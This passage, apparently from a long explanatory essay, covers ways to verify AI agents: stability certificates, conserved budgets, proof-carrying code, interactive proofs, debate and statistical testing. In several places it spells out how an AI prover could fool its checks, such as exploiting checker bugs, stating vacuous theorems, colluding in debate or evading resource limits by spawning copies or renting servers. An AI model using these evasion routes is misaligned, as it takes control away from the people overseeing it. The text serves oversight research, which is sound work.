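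They also tested random polynomial systems with two to five equations. Their model solved 10.1 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for the best earlier tool. Many of the unsolved systems may be unstable and have no Lyapunov function. Producing and checking up to 50 guesses took about 14 seconds per system, while their own sum-of-squares search took 935 seconds on average.

General language models can now do this too. Cao and colleagues' system found and verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, 25 of which have five or more state variables. In the example with the circular barrier, automatic solvers checked three of the four conditions but could not check the one containing a cosine. A language model then wrote a proof of that condition in Lean, which the checker accepted on the third attempt. The model could change only the proof, not the statement to be proved. *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You,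 2026) divides the work differently, with a language model proposing the form of the function and an optimisation program calculating the coefficients.

Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier methods on the problems each could handle, 51 in total. These methods found certificates for 19, but only 11 of the certificates passed a check of the exact conditions. Four failed, and the check was inconclusive for the other four. Earlier tools had often allowed a small numerical tolerance or left out a region around the resting state.

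Yarbrough and colleagues train networks that consist of linear pieces and check each piece separately. A linear function on a region with flat sides is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that $V$ is positive. Showing that $V$ falls takes a more expensive search, because the system's own equations are not linear. These are some of their results:

| System | State variables | Time to find and verify $V$ |
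|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 11 s |
| Lorenz equations, in a stable setting | 3 | 43 s |
| Two-link robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | 53 min |
| Epidemic spreading through a network | 10 | 77 s |

The proofs leave out the region within a millionth of the resting state. The robot arm shows that the difficulty of checking such functions doesn't depend only on the number of variables. But *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the computation needed grows rapidly with that number and can eventually become prohibitive. Ten variables are very few compared with the thousands of numbers in one layer of a large language model.

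### Stable systems without a simple proof

Sometimes a search fails because no function of the chosen kind exists. In 2011 Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo found a simple example:

$$\dot x = -x + xy, \qquad \dot y = -y.$$

Every run of this system converges to (0, 0), and the Lyapunov function $V = \log(1 + x^2) + y^2$ proves it. No polynomial of any degree is a Lyapunov function for the system, and *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) shows that no ratio of two polynomials is one either.

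A polynomial $V$ fails because $x$ can grow very large before it shrinks. A run that starts at (1, 20) passes through about (8,900,000, 1) on its way to rest, and $V$ has to be lower there than at the start. As the starting value of $y$ increases, a polynomial's value far out along the run grows exponentially, while its value at the start grows only like a power of $y$, so the later value eventually exceeds the starting one. The logarithm grows slowly enough to avoid this.

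Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, call this arguably "the next simplest system" after linear ones. Every stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives a stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function, even close to the resting state. Liu and Fitzsimmons published another example, a two-variable system in which every term has degree three, in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026).

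Yarbrough and colleagues' method takes about 8 seconds to find a neural Lyapunov function $V$ for the 2011 system on the box where $x$ and $y$ are between −10 and 10. But this function only covers a run while it stays inside the box. A run that starts at (1, 10) leaves the box, and $x$ exceeds 800 before the run returns. To guarantee anything about all later times, the verifier must find a value $v$ such that the region around the origin where $V \le v$ lies entirely inside the box, and consider only runs that start in that region.

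A better choice of functions can't remove the difficulty altogether. Ahmadi also proved that deciding whether a polynomial system is stable is strongly NP-hard, even if all its terms have the same degree.

### Components that nobody can model

So far the verifier has needed the equations of the whole system, apart from disturbances within a known range. In 1972 the control theorist Jan Willems published a theory that can replace the equations of some components with a limit on what each one exchanges with its surroundings.

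Willems called a system *dissipative* if it has a *storage function* $S(x) \ge 0$ that never rises by more than the outside supplies:

$$S(x(T)) - S(x(0)) \;\le\; \int_0^T w(t)\,dt \qquad \text{for every } T \ge 0.$$

The *supply rate* $w$ depends on the system's inputs and outputs. If $w$ is their product, such as force times velocity or voltage times current, the system is *passive*. A passive system can store energy and give it back but cannot create any. If two passive systems are connected so that each takes in whatever energy the other gives out, the combined system is also passive, and its stored energy is the sum of theirs.

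Suppose we attach a motor to the pendulum's pivot and let a program that nobody understands control it. If the motor applies a torque $\tau$, the pendulum's energy changes at the rate

$$\dot V = -c\,\omega^2 + \tau\omega.$$

The term $\tau\omega$ is the power the motor supplies. A motor with no power source and no initial stored energy can brake the pendulum, store some of the energy it absorbs and return it later, but it can never return more than it has absorbed. With such a motor, the pendulum's energy never exceeds its initial 4.9 joules, whatever the program computes.

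If the motor's battery holds 2 joules, the pendulum's energy never exceeds 6.9 joules, and the pendulum never swings beyond about 73 degrees. Going over the top takes 19.6 joules, so no program can do it with a battery that holds less than 14.7 joules. The verifier has to be right about the battery and the pendulum, but it doesn't need to know anything about the program.

Prajna and Jadbabaie allow barrier certificates to use the same kind of fact. The verifier may assume that the running total of some quantity $\varphi(x, d)$ over time never becomes negative. It then needs a constant $\sigma \ge 0$ such that $\nabla B \cdot f + \sigma\varphi \le 0$. For the motor without a battery, $\varphi = -\tau\omega$ is the power flowing into the motor. With $\sigma = 1$ and $B$ equal to the pendulum's energy minus 4.9 joules, the two motor terms cancel and leave $-c\,\omega^2$, which is never positive.

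### What could take the place of energy for an AI agent?

An AI agent's state includes the activity of its network, its files and everything it has changed in the outside world. The verifier can ignore most of this if it can measure a quantity that no action can raise beyond a known amount and that must be high before the agent can do the harm in question.

Money is the clearest example. An agent with a prepaid card can't spend more than the card holds, just as the motor can't supply more than its battery and the pendulum have given it. But an agent can also commit its company to future payments. If it signs a five-year contract, the company's obligations grow while the amounts paid and pending stay the same. The function must therefore include the most the company could owe under all the contracts the agent has signed, and each signature must pass the same check as a payment.

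Computing time works too, even for an agent that can start copies of itself. Suppose the agent has 100 processor-hours and must give each copy some of its own remaining hours. If every hour of running uses up an hour of the allowance, the hours used plus the hours left, added up over the agent and all its copies, always come to 100, so they must all eventually stop. The guarantee fails if each new copy receives a fresh 100 hours, or if the agent can rent a server elsewhere.

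The function's value can be a set instead of a number, such as the set of all access rights held by an agent and its helpers. If an agent can pass on only the rights it already has, this set never grows, however many helpers the agent creates. For example, an agent that can read the customer database but has no right to change it can't acquire that right by creating helpers. It could still acquire the right by finding a password in a file or asking an administrator, so the proof has to cover those routes as well.

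For many harms that people worry about, nobody knows a suitable quantity. Information is not conserved, since an agent that reveals a secret still has it and can reveal it again. A verifier could limit the number of characters an agent sends, but a password is only a few characters long. Influence over people is even harder to limit. An email takes almost no resources to send, uses no new access rights and may persuade an employee to transfer a million dollars. To rule that out, the verifier would need a function of the employee's beliefs that limits how far any message can change them.

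## Can the stronger system supply a proof for the weaker one to check?

A verifier that could never have found a Lyapunov function can often check one that someone else proposes. It can handle much larger tasks the same way, by requiring the stronger system to supply both a result and a proof that it is correct. The verifier then has to trust its own check but not the stronger system.

### Checking a product without multiplying

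A simple example is a test that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a powerful computer multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices, $A$ and $B$, and reports the answer $C$. The usual method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. Faster methods exist, but none is known that needs only about $n^2$. The verifier picks a column $r$ of $n$ random zeros and ones and checks whether

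$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

This takes three products of a matrix and a column, or about $3n^2$ multiplications. For $n = 10{,}000$, that is 300 million instead of a trillion.

If $C$ is right, the two sides are always equal. If $C$ is wrong, the matrix $D = AB - C$ has an entry $d_{ij}$ that isn't zero. Switching $r_j$ between 0 and 1 changes row $i$ of $Dr$ by $d_{ij}$, so at most one of the two choices makes that row zero. The test therefore detects the error with probability at least 1/2. Suppose the true product is the first matrix below and the computer reports the second:

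$$\begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns (0, 1) and (1, 1) reveal the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it. After twenty rounds with fresh random columns, the chance of missing an error is at most $2^{-20}$, less than one in a million. For $n = 10{,}000$, the verifier does about 6 billion multiplications over those twenty rounds.

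This bound holds for every wrong answer, including one from an adversary who has studied the test, as long as the adversary doesn't know the random columns in advance. If it did, it could choose errors that cancel out. A program's author can defeat a fixed 128-step test by having the program misbehave only from step 129, but can't evade Freivalds' test this way.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

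George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from a source it doesn't trust. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, and the program's author sends a proof along with the program. The receiving computer works out a formula from the program and the policy which, if true, implies that the program obeys the policy. It then checks that the proof proves this formula. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof fails this check or the altered program is also safe.

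Necula and Peter Lee had tried this in 1996 with small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the program could then run at full speed without further checks.

The interval analyser found no limit on the total paid by the program that makes at most 100 payments of 50 dollars. The program's author can do the hard part, which is thinking of the missing condition that after $k$ payments the total is $50k$ and $k \le 100$. This condition implies a total of at most 5,000 dollars. Because it is an inductive invariant, the verifier only has to check that it holds at the start and that a single round preserves it.

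### Small checkers and very long proofs

For more complicated claims, people use *proof assistants* such as Lean and Rocq, which are languages for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A relatively small program, the *kernel*, does the checking and accepts a step only if it follows from a fixed set of rules. Everything that helps to find the proof, including any AI, can remain outside the trusted base. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up while writing a proof, because the checker will reject anything invalid and the model can try again.

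AI lets people obtain much longer proofs. Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark at the time, has about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was an open problem until November 2026, has 17.4 million lines. Six checkers have accepted it, but nobody can yet explain why it works, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

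### What the proofs of 2026 cover

The longest of these proofs concern ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which feed many automatically generated inputs to an entry point of a library and watch for crashes. Claude replaced this sampling with proofs about all inputs up to a certain size.

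EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for each of 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Reading them at one line per second without a break would take almost six years. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof. The report adds that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library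 for reading XML files. Claude had to repair some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

The trusted base includes Rocq's kernel, the formal statement for each entry point, and a model of the machine. The model assumes a RISC-V processor, a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and certain Linux behaviour. The compiler doesn't have to be trusted, because the proofs are about the compiled program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for verifying x86 programs in compiled form too. However, a proof about the RISC-V version of a library doesn't cover the x86 version that most servers run. "Doesn't crash" is also a coarse property, so a library that unpacks files could satisfy it and still unpack them incorrectly.

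Google DeepMind's proofs about the messaging app Signal cover more than crashes. For example, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties. People have to trust those lines, which would still fill a book of about 500 pages. The proofs apply to a small program built from Signal's code for one-to-one conversations, not to the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

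A proof in pure mathematics needs no model of a machine. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, states that every such group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version with 43.1 million lines of Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff and dozens of AI agents produced this version in 24 days.

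The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, along with many small slips. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. About a hundred mathematicians had contributed to the original proof, so many experts had missed these problems.

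To rely on the result, a reader has to trust Lean's kernel and the axioms, and check that the definitions match what mathematicians mean. One bad axiom can make everything provable, so a careful verifier always asks for the list of axioms a proof uses. For example, van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, stated the classification in Lean years before anyone had a computer-checked proof of it. To leave out proofs, he openly added an axiom that any statement is true.

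### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

The verifier can sometimes avoid reading a long proof by questioning the prover. Suppose a colour-blind person has two pens that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the pens behind their back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. A friend who can tell the pens apart will always answer correctly, but one who can't has less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right twenty times in a row.

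Computer scientists call such an exchange an *interactive proof*. The verifier has limited computing power and asks random questions, while the prover may be arbitrarily powerful and dishonest. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a very small chance of convincing it of a false one. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, which need only a reasonable amount of memory but may take an astronomical amount of time. This result is known as IP = PSPACE. In principle, a prover could convince a chess novice this way that White can force a win within 200 moves, if that is true, though the prover's calculation would be impossibly long.

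The main tool is the *sum-check protocol*, which verifies the sum of a polynomial over all combinations of zeros and ones. Take

$$g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y.$$

Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the sum is 9. The verifier could easily add four numbers, but with 50 variables there would be more than $10^{15}$ to add.

In the first round, the prover sums $g$ over $y$ only and sends the result as a polynomial in $x$. The correct polynomial is $g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 7x + 1$. The verifier checks that the values of the polynomial it received at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ add up to the claimed sum. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 101, so the verifier then picks a random $x$ from 0 to 100. Suppose it picks 5.

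| | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 9 | 10 |
| Polynomial sent | $7x + 1$ | $8x + 1$ |
| Check at 0 and 1 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Value at $x = 5$ | 36 | 41 |
| True value of $g(5, 0) + g(5, 1)$ | 36 | 36 |

The dishonest prover passes the first check but now has to defend another false claim, that $g(5, 0) + g(5, 1)$ is 41. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the prover escapes only if the verifier picks that point, a 1 in 101 chance. The next round deals with $y$ in the same way. At the end, the verifier itself calculates a single value of $g$ and compares it with the prover's last claim.

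This method can prove a coarse property, such as that a program never overspends. Suppose the program reads 50 bits, and a formula describes which inputs make it overspend. We can turn the formula into a polynomial by replacing "$x$ and $y$" with $xy$ and "not $x$" with $1 - x$. The polynomial is 1 for inputs that cause overspending and 0 for the others, so the program never overspends if and only if the polynomial's values over all inputs sum to 0. The verifier needs 50 short rounds to check this sum, instead of about $10^{15}$ tests. If the prime is about $2^{61}$ and no variable has an exponent above 10, a dishonest prover succeeds with probability below one in $10^{15}$.

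But the prover still has to add up all $10^{15}$ values. For inputs of 1,000 bits, no real prover could do this. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) addresses the prover's workload. It divides a calculation into layers and uses sum-check to reduce a claim about each layer to a claim about the one before, until the only claim left is about the input. The prover does a manageable amount of work beyond the calculation itself. The verifier's work is roughly proportional to the size of the input plus the number of layers, so it saves the most work on wide, shallow calculations.

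One run of a neural network is a computation of this kind. A company could use such a protocol to check that an answer came from a particular model and not from a cheaper one, but not to check whether the answer was any good.

### When the computation consults a person

The last step of sum-check is a problem when part of the calculation is a human judgement, because the verifier needs the value of $g$ at a random point such as (5, 20). A formula can be evaluated there, but a person who can judge whether clause 5 of a contract is fair can't answer a question that lies partway between two clauses. Computer scientists call a component like this person, which answers questions but can't be inspected, an *oracle*.

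No protocol can solve the problem in general. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that some calculations with an oracle have no efficient interactive proof. To see why, suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 10,000 of its clauses are. If one clause is bad and the prover lies about it, a verifier who reads 100 random clauses will find it only 1 percent of the time.

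Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough in two special cases. In one, the calculation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then check a random sample whose size is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. If more than 1 percent of the answers are wrong, a sample of 500 has a more than 99 percent chance of including a wrong one. The prover must also show that it asked the right questions, which takes more work when some of them depend on earlier answers.

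They consider robustness a natural assumption because human judgement is unreliable anyway, and they suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help with the contract. Asking three people about each clause gives 30,000 answers, and changing two of them can still reverse the result. Many safety properties have the same form.

In the other special case, the oracle itself is a low-degree polynomial, so it does have a value at (5, 20), and the verifier needs to consult it only once. A database can be converted into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do this for human judgement.

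### Two provers who disagree

A second prover can solve the contract problem. If one AI vouches for all 10,000 clauses and a rival points to the bad one, the human only has to read that clause. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this approach, called *debate*, in 2018. They showed that a judge who listens to two opposing provers can settle every problem in PSPACE, even when the calculation uses an oracle.

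Their provers had unlimited computing power, which real AI systems don't. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest AI doesn't have to work much harder than it would to solve the problem alone. Roughly, one AI writes out its calculation step by step, including the human judgements it relies on, and the other picks a step to dispute. The judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements needed stays the same however long the calculation is. They extended the result to people who don't always give the same answer, and checked the main theorem for this case in Lean.

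Debate needs assumptions that Freivalds' test does not. Chen and colleagues list three: both AIs must have an incentive to argue against each other, they must be equally able, and one of them must be truthful. If two copies of the same model share a blind spot, or cooperate to deceive the judge, the judge accepts the bad clause. In an interactive proof, a single prover can't convince the verifier of a false claim, however dishonest it is.

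Even an honest and equally able opponent can fail to refute a dishonest argument. Suppose a dishonest AI presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The honest AI may know that the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the *obfuscated arguments* problem in 2020.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Small doubts about each of 1,000 steps can add up to enough doubt that the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, but only if the conclusion doesn't depend too sensitively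 on small errors in the estimates.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of bits the judge has to read in a debate needs to grow only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

### Training provers and verifiers

In work described by Chen and colleagues, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train neural networks to use these protocols to prove their answers to a fixed verifier. Training affects only how often a network succeeds in proving a correct answer. The protection against wrong answers comes from the verifier, so it holds whatever the network has learned.

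In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), Hammond and Adam-Day train the verifier as well. They tested several protocols, first on a toy graph problem and then with language models judging whether programs were correct. This approach can handle tasks for which nobody knows how to write a verifier. But a trained verifier has learned to resist only the kinds of deception that occurred in training, so without further proof its record is only test evidence.

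### Misleading theorems and faulty checkers

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the theorem stated in the file, which may not be the theorem people think it is. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by AI. Novaknown reports that about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem claimed in the corresponding paper.

A prover could do this to mislead the verifier. Suppose it proves that every agent with a valid licence stays within budget, but defines "valid licence" so that no agent can have one. The theorem is true and has a very short proof, but it doesn't limit any agent's spending.

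The best defence is to keep the prover from choosing the theorem. Necula's receiving computer works out the formula itself, and Chaudhuri and colleagues accept a proof only if it matches a specification people have already approved. The verifier can also demand an example of an agent that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Even so, verified software can still have bugs, as Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right model and specification, which no proof checker can do.

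The checker may also be faulty. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, now called Rocq. Such a bug can allow a proof of a false statement, from which every other statement follows. An honest author is unlikely to come across the bug, but a strong AI under pressure to produce a proof might find and use it. A Lean file can also run programs while Lean processes it, and those programs might interfere with the checking.

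Verifiers can guard against this by exporting the finished proof and checking it on a separate machine, using several kernels written by different people. A false proof would then have to exploit a bug in every kernel, which is why it matters that the Riemann proof passed six checkers. Engineers can also verify a kernel's code, but they must always take something on trust, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

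A proof about a real machine relies on more things being correct. For a Lean proof about a RISC-V system, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, says these include the official description of the processor and the tools that translate that description and the code into Lean. If any of these contains an error, a valid proof might not apply to the machine.

### True statements without short proofs

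Pérez-Acle showed that some safe programs have no certificate that a given sound rulebook accepts. Others have only certificates that are far too long to check. Most computer scientists believe that for any efficient way of checking written proofs, some true statements of the form "no input makes this program fail" have only exponentially long proofs.

The length of the proof depends on what the checker allows, though. If there are only 100 holes, 101 pigeons obviously can't each have their own. But in 1985 Armin Haken proved that in *resolution*, a simple proof system that many automatic solvers rely on, the number of steps needed to prove such statements grows exponentially with the number of holes. A system that can count needs only a few lines. Proof assistants like Lean let the prover introduce new concepts, so a more capable prover can often find a much shorter proof.

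Interaction also helps, as when the sum-check protocol replaced $10^{15}$ tests with 50 rounds. But the most practical answer, as with an analyser's false alarms, is to refuse the program and let the AI write one that is easier to prove safe, perhaps just by adding a spending check before each payment.

### Which shortages a certificate makes up for

Certificates work best when the verifier lacks time. A small kernel can check a proof that took dozens of AI agents weeks to write, and Freivalds' test can check the product of two large matrices with less than a hundredth of the work of computing it. Certificates also help when the verifier isn't ingenious enough to find a proof itself, because following a step is much easier than thinking of it. A verifier short of memory can check a long proof piece by piece.

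Such proofs help much less when the verifier lacks knowledge. A digital signature can prove that an invoice came from a particular supplier's key, but no proof can show that the supplier will deliver the goods. The colour-blind person learns that the pens differ, which they couldn't see for themselves, but still doesn't know which one is red.

The verifier's lack of strategic skill matters less when it checks a certificate than when it negotiates, because persuasion has no effect on a proof-checking kernel. A cunning prover has to look for a mistake in the trusted base or persuade people to accept its program without a proof. The company should therefore make its payment service run the check automatically, and no one should be able to waive it because the agent says the matter is urgent.

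An AI that can prove things about the programs it writes can't necessarily prove things about itself. To prove that it never deceives its employer, it would need an exact definition of deception, which nobody knows how to write. If a more capable AI proposed a definition, its overseers would have to trust that it had chosen the right theorem to prove.

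## How much can testing guarantee?

When nobody can supply a proof, a company can still test its agent and count the failures. Suppose it picks 10,000 invoices at random from those the agent will handle, and the agent pays the right amount every time. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of invoices and how the company picked them, not on whether the agent is a ten-line script or a trillion-parameter network. Testing therefore suits a verifier that doesn't understand the system it checks. A barrier certificate can also bound the probability of failure, but only if the verifier knows how likely each step is.

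### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails on any given invoice with probability $p$, whatever happens on the others. The chance that it handles $n$ invoices without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance, we solve

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

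If an agent's failure rate were $3/n$ or higher, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing $n$ independent tests without a failure. When an agent does pass them all, statisticians therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below $3/n$, and call this the *rule of three*. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the agent fails once during the test, the 95 percent bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

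After 10,000 clean payments, the bound is 0.03 percent, which still allows 30,000 failures over 100 million payments. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million payments, the company would need 300 million clean trials.

The 95 percent describes the test, not the probability that this agent is good. Suppose a developer builds twenty agents that all fail at a rate of $3/n$. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. A verifier who hears only about the agent that passed will greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

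Predicting future performance also requires an initial belief about the failure rate. Someone who initially considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely should, after $n$ trials without failure, assign a probability of $(n+1)/(2n+1)$ to the next $n$ also being free of failures. For large $n$, this is barely more than half. A clean test therefore gives reassurance only for a period of use much shorter than the test.

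Measuring a failure rate takes more trials than bounding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million trials.

### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In civil aviation, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Demonstrating that failure rate by the rule of three takes 3 billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years.

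In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered an even stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this target fails once every 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 computers running side by side, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Faster testing can help if a system receives few inputs. If it receives one a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.14 million years of inputs can be tested in 16 days. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs per second, so tests of that length would save no time.

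Fixing each bug as it appears doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take more than 300,000 years of running it.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so the ones that remain are rarer and removing them helps less. In one command and control system, increasing the total testing time almost twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only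 another long run without failures can give testers confidence that it didn't.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, and found that this helps, but not enough to demonstrate such high reliability for complex software. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises the same difficulty, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. A proof can guarantee more than testing if the property is narrow enough. Astrée's proof that the Airbus software has no run-time errors covers every flight, which no amount of testing could do.

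### What test drives can show

In the United States, 1.09 people die in road accidents for every 100 million miles driven. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculate that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the testers would need to see about 96 deaths.

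Less serious events are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a driverless car crashes no more often. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) adds that the cars must meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and equally often.

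Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis covers 270 million miles and has 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock use, human drivers would injure about 200 people over that distance. An 82 percent drop is far too large to be luck, so if the comparison with human drivers is fair, it is strong evidence that the taxis are less prone to injury crashes.

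The driving record is weaker evidence about deaths. Average human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, with a 5 percent chance of causing none. So even a record with no deaths would barely show that the cars are no deadlier than average. Showing a death rate 82 percent below the human average would take about 1.5 billion miles without a death.

The injury figure is also very weak evidence about rare situations. If some taxis drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway and nobody was hurt, the 82 percent figure wouldn't change. Freeway closures account for a tiny share of the miles, so a car could handle them badly every time and still have an excellent average.

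### Conformal prediction

For some tasks, the verifier wants to know how far off an answer is likely to be. Suppose an agent forecasts the final cost of each order a company places. *Conformal prediction*, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, uses past errors to put a range around each new forecast:

1. Take 99 past orders that played no part in building the forecaster, and note how far each forecast was from the real cost.
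2. Sort these errors and find the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 40 dollars.
3. For the next order, state that the cost will be within 40 dollars of the forecast.

This statement is correct with probability at least 95 percent if the new order comes from the same source as the old ones. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so it has a 95 percent chance of being one of the 95 smallest. With $n$ past cases and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the verifier uses the error with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

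The forecaster can be as complicated or as bad as we like, although a bad one will give a very wide range. The cases only need to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they are equally likely to turn up in any order.

The 95 percent is an average over all the samples and new orders the company might have drawn. If each sample has 99 orders, about one sample in twenty leads to a range that is right less than 91 percent of the time. The guarantee also doesn't apply to any single case. If 95 percent of orders are for stationery and 5 percent are for servers, the range could be right for all the stationery and wrong for every server. The company can calculate a separate range for servers if it has enough past server orders, but it can't do this for every kind of order. If suppliers change how they set prices next month, the new orders won't be exchangeable with the old ones and the guarantee will no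 longer hold.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Ordinary tests record only whether a response was acceptable, so a near miss counts the same as a comfortable pass. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the probability that each test query makes the model misbehave, then studies how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

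Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of misbehaviour that only one query in $n$ reaches. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that in many cases

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

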